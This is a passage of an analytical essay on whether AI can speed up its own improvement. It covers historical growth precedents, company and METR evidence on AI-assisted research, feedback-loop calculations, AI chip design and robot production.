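Steam did matter later, mainly because it made land less of a constraint. Nearly all energy had once depended on land, because draught animals needed fodder, workers needed food and firewood came from forests. Coal supplied half of the energy used in England and Wales in 1700 and 92 per cent in 1850. A 1 per cent increase in land would have raised output by 0.54 per cent before 1760, but by 0.29 per cent by 1860. If Bouscasse and colleagues ignore this change, their estimate of productivity growth after 1800 rises from 5 to 16 per cent per decade. Much of what looks like faster invention was therefore the easing of the land constraint.

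The forum post *Explosive growth from substitution* suggests that AI could speed up growth by making labour less essential, as steam did with land during the Industrial Revolution. On this reading, the Industrial Revolution is a better precedent for the argument from flexibility than for the argument from self-improvement. However, the post points out that labour has far more varied uses than farmland, and even the importance of land took a century to fall by half.

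### How far to trust the figures

Economic historians disagree about the basic facts of English growth. The most comprehensive earlier estimates, by Gregory Clark, imply that productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues find that it was 95 per cent higher in 1850 than in 1500, and Robert Allen estimated a rise of 162 per cent in agriculture alone. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues found slow but steady growth in output per person from 1270 onwards.

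Bouscasse and colleagues trace part of the gap to an error in Clark's 2010 series that created a false drop of more than a fifth around 1550. Clark also remarked that the fluctuations in the series, if real, would be "quite inexplicable". But the new estimates have weaknesses too, because they use Clark's own figures for building workers' wages and assume that people worked the same number of days each year. Allowing for evidence that working years grew longer raises estimated productivity growth to 3 per cent per decade before 1800 and 6 per cent afterwards, though growth still begins around 1600.

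England has some of the world's best records for this period, but even there the very slow growth that Kremer's figures imply for 1200 to 1500 lies within Bouscasse and colleagues' margin of error, so their estimates cannot rule it out. The global figures behind Kremer's theory and Hanson's eras are much less certain, since nobody counted the world's population or measured its output for most of that time. The evidence that growth is far faster now than it was a thousand years ago is overwhelming, but it is uncertain whether the growth rate rose smoothly or in jumps, so the case for a self-reinforcing loop is uncertain too.

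The English records are more informative about how slowly technology produced new inventors. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that doubling real income raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade. Even at the higher figure, a century of doubled income would have made the population only about 80 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been, and few of the extra people would have become inventors. By contrast, AI systems that do research could multiply as soon as a data centre installed more efficient software. The earlier loops had no comparable effect, because people did the inventing and their number did not rise with the quality of the machines. AI also lacks this effect as long as people still do the essential parts of the research.

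## How far AI now improves its own software

Most of the evidence on how much research AI already does in place of people comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which measure how their own staff use products the companies sell.

### What the extra code is worth

By May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's production code, and Anthropic reports that its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The daily amount had been flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb when Claude could run code as well as suggest it. Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure only quantity. Some of the extra work would also not have been done without Claude. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to a class of software errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four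 years. Anthropic is unlikely to have paid someone to do that, so the fixes were probably worth much less than four years of an engineer's time.

Thomas Kwa of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, draws a stronger conclusion from the same figure. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time writing code, and the rest of their work, such as planning and interpreting results, strictly limits what they achieve. If code took no time to write, they could do twice as much of the other work and would have no use for more than twice the code. An eightfold rise in code therefore means either that the extra code can replace some of the other work or that much of the extra code has little value. Kwa thinks it plausible that researchers have become more than twice as productive, though some colleagues disagree.

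Anthropic also polled 130 of its researchers in March 2026. Their median estimate was that they produced four times as much with a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, and put the gain to its research and development as a whole at well under twofold, since research needs computing power as well as people. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asks how Anthropic worded the question and how long people spent answering it. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, and cited its own research showing that such answers tend to be badly calibrated.

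OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to the best agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The median answer was 40 per cent, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). This question is harder to answer with a flattering guess. If 60 people with agents produce as much as 100 without them, agents raise output per person by about two-thirds, far less than a fourfold increase. This estimate assumes that output is proportional to headcount and that the alternative is no agents at all.

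### Running experiments and choosing them

Anthropic gives each new model the same test of experimental skill. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that these are not real-world training speed-ups, because the result depends on how inefficient the original code is. The large improvement from one model to the next is more informative.

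Somebody still has to decide which experiments are worth running. To test how well models do this, Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had chosen a poor next step. It showed each model the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It preferred the step proposed by the best model of November 2025 in 51 per cent of cases, and the one proposed by Mythos Preview in 64 per cent.

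This test favours the model, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human choice could be improved on. Mythos Preview still failed to win in more than a third of cases. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. The rise since November is better evidence than the 64 per cent figure, although both depend on one Claude model judging another.

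Claude has also completed a whole project with little guidance. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours of running time, at a computing cost of roughly $18,000. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

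*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* found that open-ended research is still difficult for the leading agents. The researchers call this finding tentative and want a larger sample and newer models. They acknowledge that they are known for a particular position on recursive self-improvement. They recruited collaborators who did not all share it and reported where the team disagreed.

### Where OpenAI's agents succeed and fail

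OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) covers ordinary research work rather than set tests. The company estimates that in October its agents finished, without human intervention, 46 per cent of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimated rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

Success rates vary widely around the average, depending on the task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of tasks that required writing complex code for inference, which means running a finished model for its users.

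These differences also make the trend hard to interpret, because researchers changed the kinds of task they delegated. At October's success rates, agents given equal numbers of monitoring and inference-code tasks would complete 52 per cent of them. If researchers then made three-quarters of the tasks monitoring, the agents would complete about 66 per cent without having become any better. Some of OpenAI's reported improvement may therefore come from researchers learning what to delegate, which is a real gain for the company but is weaker evidence that the models improved.

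OpenAI's September figures had a similar problem. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but available computing power had also grown substantially. High-level planning made up only a small part of what agents did. The Rundown AI adds that OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes from its success charts.

The clearest change is that AI now contributes to research ideas. Researchers interviewed by OpenAI credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped to generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. They still complained about the agents' research judgment. At Anthropic, Claude led 26 per cent of AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1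 per cent in February. "Led" means that it did most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision, and the measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

### Whether progress itself is faster

If agents do more of the work, better models should arrive sooner. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR tried to test this. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

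The estimate depends on the method of analysis and the models included. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

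Outsiders have to take much of the reasoning behind these judgments on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR's conclusions are still more credible than a company's own, because METR took no payment from Anthropic and could share its main conclusions freely.

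The result also matters under Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises this as progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reaches the milder conclusion that the models of mid-July may plausibly have passed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

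### Turning the figures into a test

Twice the speed is not the same as self-sustaining acceleration, since AI companies have also been adding staff and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues separate the two with a condition that multiplies three elasticities:

Return to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which includes both people and computing power. It equals λ/β in the research equation. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort have each been tripling every year, which gives a return of 1. At that return, progress gets harder as efficiency rises, and each doubling of efficiency doubles the effort needed to keep up the pace.

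The last term measures how much a more efficient algorithm improves the model. Comparing models trained with different amounts of computing power gives a value of about 6.5, if capability is measured as the exponential of the Epoch index. Doubling efficiency then adds about 4.5 points (6.5 × ln 2) to the index.

The remaining term, the middle one, is how much more research a laboratory can do with a model that scores one point higher. With the other two terms at 1 and 6.5, it has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent per point. (Percentages here compound continuously.) Cunningham and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

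They estimate the actual gain by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not convincingly shown that AI helped engineers. The two models are 16 points apart. If research effort has risen fourfold since then, as the Anthropic poll suggests, the gain per point is ln 4 ÷ 16, or about 9 per cent. Reaching the threshold over 16 points would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

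Multiplying the three terms gives a loop strength of 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56. When efficiency doubles, the model gains 4.5 points, which raises research effort by 48 per cent. Research effort would have to double to keep up the pace, so progress slows unless the company hires more people or buys more chips. Ord's equation rests on the assumption that doubling efficiency would double the number of AI researchers. The calibration replaces that assumption with an estimate that is only about half as favourable.

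### Which inputs are guesses

Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence for the middle term. The poll measured how much individual employees thought they produced, while the test requires the gain in total research effort, including the part that depends on computing power. The poll was also about Mythos Preview, but the 16-point lead belongs to a different model, Opus 4.8.

The return to research is uncertain too. The assumed tripling of algorithmic efficiency comes from a 2024 study of pretraining alone. Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that efficiency improves tenfold each year when all stages of development are included. Research effort may also be growing faster than assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

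| Assumption | Gain needed per point | Gain achieved per point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original calculation | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
| AI has doubled research effort, not quadrupled it | 15% | 4% | 0.28 |
| Research effort grows fivefold a year, not threefold | 23% | 9% | 0.38 |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 points | 15% | 17% | 1.13 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold | 7% | 9% | 1.18 |

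Two of these changes are enough to take the loop past the threshold, and neither is far-fetched. The fourth row matters because the 9 per cent is an average since February 2025, while the condition depends on the value of the next point. Cunningham and colleagues expect that value to be rising. The second row moves the loop further from the threshold, and it fits Anthropic's statement that the gain to research as a whole was well short of twofold. The calculation therefore helps organise the evidence, but it cannot yet establish which side of the threshold AI research is on.

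The middle term can also be estimated without surveys. If companies spend their research budgets sensibly, the gain per point equals the share of the budget spent on running AI agents, multiplied by a number for how well a more capable model substitutes for a larger quantity of agents. Existing estimates put that number between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, running agents would have to account for half of all research spending to reach the threshold, and at 0.15 no share would be large enough.

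No laboratory publishes the share of its research spending that goes to agents, but OpenAI's November report gives a first hint. It valued the median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. Agents have become a large expense, though experiments may still cost much more.

METR's finding of a doubled pace is compatible with a loop strength of 0.56. If an improvement of 1 leads to a further 0.56, which leads to another 0.31, and so on, the total is 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3. A loop below the threshold can therefore more than double the pace of progress, provided that staff and computing power keep growing as before. Conversely, if AI caused the whole 1.9-fold acceleration and has had its full effect, the loop strength is a little under 0.5. The two estimates are closer than their quality would lead us to expect. Their agreement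 also doesn't rule out a stronger loop, because the pace would also double before rising further in a loop above the threshold.

### Does computing power for experiments limit the loop?

Agents can propose ideas faster than a laboratory can test them. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and about 10 per cent for the final training of its models. If testing each idea takes a lot of computing, additional agents may have to wait for the same chips.

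Whether they would depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experimental computing power. Suppose the two start as equal inputs, and the number of AI researchers rises a hundredfold while computing power stays fixed. Research effort would almost double if the elasticity were 0.5 and rise thirtyfold if it were 2, by the formula used earlier for machines and labour.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this elasticity from changes in wages and computing prices at four leading laboratories between 2014 and 2024. In their simpler model, researchers and computing power were good substitutes. When they accounted for the growing size of the models used in experiments, the two were complements. The answer therefore depends on whether ideas have to be tested at close to full size, which the data could not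 settle. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive. They propose giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power or, more cheaply, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice as much of either.

Agents could ease the limit on computing power by choosing experiments well. A laboratory that got the same findings from half the computing power would in effect have doubled its supply. But this would help only as long as models kept getting better at choosing experiments. Money could also ease the limit. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and notes that revenue pays for more computing. The loop's speed therefore also depends on the supply of chips and power.

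New algorithms may also be useful only in ever larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and colleagues' finding that algorithmic progress in pretraining has been faster at large scale (about 2.5 times a year) than at small scale (about 1.5 times). In the extreme case, better algorithms would add nothing until a company had enough computing power to use them, and self-improvement would stall whenever computing power stopped growing, however many ideas the agents produced. This evidence is ambiguous, though, because researchers who expected more computing power every year had little reason to look for algorithms that worked without it.

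METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. METR's assessment is the most direct evidence available, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

### Whether the gains stay with easily checked work

A program can measure how fast training code runs and test whether it still works, so an AI agent can try thousands of versions without human help. Nobody can check a research strategy or a business plan that way. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The self-improvement loop needs only narrow capabilities, so AI could rapidly get better at mathematics, programming and making AI more efficient without a matching acceleration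 in the broad capabilities that would raise economic growth.

The same problem can arise within AI research. Suppose that training a model has two steps, each using half the computing power, and agents can improve only one. If they cut the computing power that step needs by 90 per cent, the total falls by 45 per cent. Even if they cut it to zero, the total falls only by half. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall until agents learned to improve the other step. Anthropic has run into a similar problem: human review of code has become a bottleneck because Claude writes code faster than people can read it.

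Most of the measurements above come from work with clear goals. METR's doubled pace applies to well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up comes from an exercise with an automatic score. Anthropic does report rapid gains on its most open-ended programming tasks, where Claude's success rate rose 50 percentage points in six months to 76 per cent in May 2026, but another copy of Claude judged the results. OpenAI's results suggest that ease of checking only partly explains where AI does well. Engineers can time and test inference code, yet agents failed at three-quarters of those tasks.

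AI's effects on the wider economy were still small when Cunningham and colleagues wrote. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. This is consistent with a narrow acceleration, but equally consistent with slow adoption. Narrow progress could also spread to other areas. For example, an agent trying to raise benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn on the job from a few examples, which would be useful almost everywhere.

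### What the shorter forecasts rest on

Forecasters had not expected AI to speed up its own development so much so soon. In a 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines chips and better algorithms, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting contests, gave 8 per cent. Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only a 1.15 to 1.3 times speed-up for 2026.

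According to Mowshowitz, METR's assessment led many people to shorten their forecasts. A doubled pace is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, and a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Mowshowitz's own forecast was already short and changed only slightly. He notes that six weeks earlier, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

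The extrapolation starts from METR's estimate and shares its weaknesses, including the redactions, the guess that AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration, and the fall from 1.9 to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Cotra works from the same assessment, so the two writers' agreement is less independent than it seems.

Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, separately extrapolates from Anthropic's data on who leads its research. He projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. But Claude's share rose from under 1 to 26 per cent while researchers could hand over the easiest work first, and the remaining tasks are likely to include the weak links.

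A doubled pace would lead to automated researchers within about a year only if the acceleration compounds. Cotra describes superintelligence within a year as a "naive extrapolation" that depends on this compounding. With a loop strength of 0.56, the pace would level off at a little over twice the old one. If the strength rises past one as agents take over more of the work, the earlier dates become reasonable, and OpenAI's rising success rates point in that direction. OpenAI's target for a fully automated researcher is March 2028.

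## How far AI designs and builds its own hardware

An AI system can improve its own hardware by designing better chips, which is a kind of self-improvement, or by producing more of them, which is a kind of self-replication. AI already does some of the design work, but people still carry out or supervise nearly all of the production. Better chips or more of them could matter a great deal to the software loop, because researchers with more computing power can run more experiments.

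### The stages of chip design

Engineers first use a specialised language such as Verilog to describe what a chip's circuits should do. They then verify that the circuits behave correctly, because fixing a mistake after manufacture can take months. Software translates the description into a network of tiny components, and layout determines where each component goes. Sending the finished layout to a factory is called tape-out. Programmers also write kernels, the low-level code that the chip runs to carry out operations such as multiplying tables of numbers.

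Computers have helped with most of these stages since the 1980s. Newer AI systems also propose changes that engineers once had to think of themselves.

### Google's disputed layouts

Google's AlphaChip, introduced in 2020, lays out a chip by placing its large blocks, such as memory, on a grid one at a time. Once all the blocks are in place, a program scores the result for wire length, density and congestion, and AlphaChip adjusts its strategy to score better next time, a method called reinforcement learning.

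AlphaChip is designed to improve with practice. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that, on one open-source processor, an unpractised version took 48 hours to come close to the result a practised version reached in six. Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in one generation of its AI chips, the Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), 15 in another and 25 in a third. According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, the chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its most advanced products.

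Other researchers doubt that the layouts are as good as Google says. Markov (2023), in *The False Dawn*, concluded that AlphaChip did worse than human designers, commercial software and simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes and mostly keeps the ones that help. Goldie and colleagues replied that Markov had relied on two flawed tests. They said one came from an unpublished paper that Markov had co-written, and the other gave AlphaChip no practice beforehand, a twentieth of the usual number of machines for gathering experience, and too little training. They added that *Nature*, which published the original work, investigated the complaints and upheld the work.

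Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, who ran the second test, repeated it in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, later revised). They used the pre-trained version that Google had released, ten times as many machines as before, twice the suggested amount of training and more modern chip designs. Simulated annealing and human experts still did better, with much less computing power.

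This is the stronger evidence on which method is best, because other researchers can repeat the tests. Google had not fully released its data and code by November 2025, and Communications of the ACM reports that the company did not provide the benchmarks the magazine had requested. Goldie and colleagues describe a blind internal comparison in which AlphaChip beat two commercial programs by 13 to 4 and 15 to 1, but the software licences forbid publishing such results. Google's repeated use of the layouts in very expensive chips is good evidence that they work well, but it doesn't show that an older method would have done worse. That comparison matters because AI adds to the hardware loop only where it improves on ordinary software.

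Both sides also have commercial interests. According to Goldie and colleagues, Markov held a senior post at Synopsys, which sells chip-design software. The AlphaChip team later founded Ricursive Intelligence, which was worth $4 billion after its first large funding round, according to Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an overview of AI in chip design.

### Better circuits and faster code

AlphaEvolve, a system Google announced in 2025, works on circuits and code. Google's Gemini language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and the best versions become the starting points for the next round. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming TPU, though software used later in the design process also caught them. The paper also reports that AlphaEvolve found a better way to assign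 jobs to machines, which recovered 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing power, and made an important kernel 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

The gap between 23 per cent and 1 per cent is another case of weak links. A 23 per cent speed-up reduces the kernel's running time by about 19 per cent. If that saves 1 per cent of the total, the kernel accounted for only about 5 per cent of training time, which is the most that any speed-up of it could save. At a doubling every two years, chips improve by 1 per cent in about ten days. Gemini helped to speed up its own training, which is a feedback loop, but a very weak one.

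Google has since expanded its use of the system, which Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes as a regular tool in the design of the next TPUs. The paper reports that in two days the system found better rules for managing a chip's fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. Google put one of the system's circuit designs, which its chief scientist Jeff Dean called counterintuitive, directly into the silicon. Google does not say how much faster the whole chip became as a result.

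### Whole chips in 2026

OpenAI's first custom chip, Jalapeño, is the most advanced case that has reached manufacture. OpenAI developed it with the chip company Broadcom to run finished models. Huxiu reports that it reached tape-out in about nine months, compared with the usual 18 to 24. *‘This is how AI should be used’* (Roach, 2026) also reports that OpenAI halved the typical development time. In November, OpenAI said that its models had made expert-level improvements to circuits used in the chip, and that it was applying the same approach to hardware from the chip maker AMD. The nine-month figure doesn't show exactly how much AI contributed, because Broadcom had long experience designing custom chips and this project might have taken less time than usual even without AI.

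AI agents can also produce a complete design, though so far only of simpler processors. The startup Verkor gave its agents a 219-word specification and received a verified layout 12 hours later, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet*. Commercial designs usually take 18 to 36 months, but they are far more complicated. daily.dev compares Verkor's processor to an Intel Celeron from 2011 and notes that the startup has tested it only in simulation.

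A more ambitious design followed in November. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, reports that a processor called Frostbite did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a conventional core. On the 15 workloads that AI had not tuned, the figure was 3.83. These large gains suggest that agents can do more than refine existing circuits. But they too come from tests before manufacture, and the conventional core was an in-order core, a simple type that carries out instructions strictly in sequence. Most AI training runs on specialised chips, so the gains would not carry over to it directly.

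Chip design suits AI in some ways, because software can check a circuit automatically, as it can check code. But training data are harder to get because, as Huxiu points out, most real designs stay inside chip companies, whereas programmers have published vast amounts of code. Partnerships may help with this. *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* (Uko, 2026) describes a plan to train a model to operate Synopsys's professional design tools. Ricursive Intelligence instead trained a language model from scratch to run its own chip-design platform, according to its *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model*.

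Companies have a strong reason to keep automating chip design. Huxiu estimates that the industry spends more than $80 billion a year on design labour, and reports that about 53 per cent of semiconductor firms struggle to find engineers who know the advanced tools. If AI agents did this work, a larger supply of chips could support more chip designers, a link that was missing in the history of Moore's law.

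### What a finished design still needs

A chip design has to be manufactured before it can compute anything. Google and OpenAI rely on outside manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan, whose most advanced plants take years to build. These plants need lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced kind. Technicians have to install and maintain the machines. The finished chips then need data centres, which need power stations and grid connections.

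Faster design therefore shortens only part of the cycle. Suppose a chip takes 21 months to design and another 12 to manufacture, test and install. Cutting the design time to nine months would shorten the cycle from 33 months to 21, or by a little over a third. Even if AI could design the chip in a day, the cycle would still take about a year.

AI can speed up some of the engineering behind production. Google DeepMind reports that Substrate, a semiconductor company, used AlphaEvolve to make its lithography simulations run several times faster. This may help Substrate develop a better process, but somebody still has to build and test the equipment. Ord's estimate of decades for a successor to today's best printing method includes time for that physical work as well as the thinking.

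Electricity generation may be slow to expand even if machines can do all the work. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) simulates an economy that starts with today's equipment and suddenly gains AI able to do any human job. Generation still takes about four years to double, because power stations require so much capital, and then two more years to double again.

### Robots that build robots

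To expand chip production without people, machines would have to build factories, power stations and more machines. Machines have helped build other machines for decades at the Japanese company Fanuc, which uses its own robotic arms to make more arms. According to Denain and Rivière's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), the world produced about 570,000 robotic arms in 2025, and production doubles only about every eight years. Robots that help make robots do not cause runaway growth if people still do the other necessary work and demand is limited.

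Production of humanoid robots is growing much faster. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025 and that output has been doubling every six months. They regard this trend as unreliable because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Few humanoids can yet do much useful work, including in robot factories.

People still run the factories that make humanoid robots. RoboFab, a plant owned by the American company Agility, produces perhaps 150 to 500 humanoids a year. Agility aims for 10,000 a year, with a planned staff of 500. Denain and Rivière calculate that making 10 million a year would take about 20 factories as large as Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to operate them. Operating them would take nearly 800,000 people at RoboFab's planned staffing per square foot, though large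 factories should need fewer people for the same floor space. These figures exclude the workers who make the parts.

A shortage of parts may limit the production of humanoid robots before a shortage of workers does. Each humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. If every suitable reducer now made went into humanoids, manufacturers could produce about 500,000 robots a year, roughly 30 times as many as in 2025. Suppliers can expand, since making reducers doesn't require the clean rooms or nanometre precision that chips do. A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China if funding is unlimited, and usually two years or more in the West.

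Denain and Rivière think that if humanoid robots suddenly became useful at the end of 2027, output of 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030 would be clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible. They assume that people would manage and staff the factories. Robots could speed up later rounds of construction, but only after people had built a large number of capable ones.

### Three loops and their strength

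Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, divides AI self-improvement into three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms. In the chip technology loop, it does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips and the factories that make them.

Forethought measures each loop by r, the number of times output doubles when total input, such as research, doubles. For research, r equals λ/β. Growth again accelerates when r is above one.

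| Loop | Forethought's estimate of r | Chance that it sustains acceleration alone |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6 | about 50% |
| Chip technology | about 4, before an allowance for physical limits | about 65% |
| Chip production | above 1 | about 80% |

Forethought starts its chip technology estimate from a historical r of about 5, close to the ratio that Trammell and Korinek give for semiconductors. It multiplies this by 0.6, assuming that thinking accounts for 60 per cent of the inputs to hardware research and equipment for the rest. It then doubles the result, because better chips can make AI both more capable and more numerous. That gives 6, which Forethought lowers to 4 because the easiest improvements come first, and lowers again because some experts think today's chip technology is near its limits. The adjustments are rough, but r would have to fall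 by three-quarters from 4 to reach the threshold.

The argument for chip production again uses the model of self-replicating capital. Twice as many robots can build twice as many new ones, so r is one, and any improvement in the robots raises it above one. The main objection is weak links, since doubling the robots does not double the output of a step that still needs people.

All three percentages apply only if AI has already replaced people in the work concerned, and they don't account for regulation or other human obstacles. They are not forecasts that acceleration will happen. Forethought calls its analysis a rough research note.

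When the loops work together, their r values add, so Forethought gives a 75 per cent chance of acceleration for software and chip technology combined, and 90 per cent for all three. If the separate estimates were independent, the chance that at least one loop was strong enough would be about 83 per cent for the first two and 97 per cent for all three. Forethought's figures are lower because all the loops would be weaker if more intelligence turned out to be of little use in research.

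### Why the strongest loop is the slowest

The value of r determines whether each doubling takes less time than the last, but not how long the first one takes. A software company can deploy a better algorithm on the chips it already has, and run millions of copies of a new model as soon as training ends. A better chip has to be manufactured, and additional factories have to be built. The production loop probably has the best chance of accelerating because it includes the physical work that could hold back the other two, but that work also makes its cycles the longest.

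A feedback loop that starts slowly and speeds up can lag for years behind one that starts fast and slows down. Suppose that better software first doubles the effectiveness of computing power in six months, and each later doubling takes 10 per cent longer than the one before. Suppose also that chip production first doubles in two years, and each later doubling takes 20 per cent less time. After five years, software has improved more than 128-fold and chip production has grown about eightfold. Chip production catches up only after about nine years and then pulls rapidly ahead.

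The figures are invented, but they show why the order of events matters. Software progress might produce very capable AI while the number of chips is still growing at an ordinary pace. It could also stall before the slower loops speed up, because there isn't enough computing power for experiments.

### The industrial explosion

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, extends the production loop to the whole physical economy in three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, perhaps through phones with cameras and microphones, and brings ordinary workers and firms closer to the level of the best. Together with office workers moving into manual jobs, this might give a one-time increase in physical output of about tenfold. In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. In the third, very small machines assemble products at close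 to the fastest speed physics allows.

The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Forethought estimates by two methods that fully automated factories could double their robots in about a year with current physical technology.

The first compares what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022, American manufacturers produced about half as much value as their buildings and equipment were worth. If all of that output had been new buildings and equipment, the stock would have doubled in about two years. Better management by AI might make this doubling two to four times faster, and factories could run day and night.

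The second method is to calculate how soon a robot could pay for itself. A robot that cost $100,000 and did $240,000 of work a year would do so in five months. But expanding that fast would require building new factories in weeks, at enormous cost, so Forethought lengthens the estimate to between one and two years. It then shortens the estimate to about a year, because AI would replace the expensive human planning that goes into making a robot. Forethought gives this method less weight, and its appendix ends with a looser estimate of "a few years".

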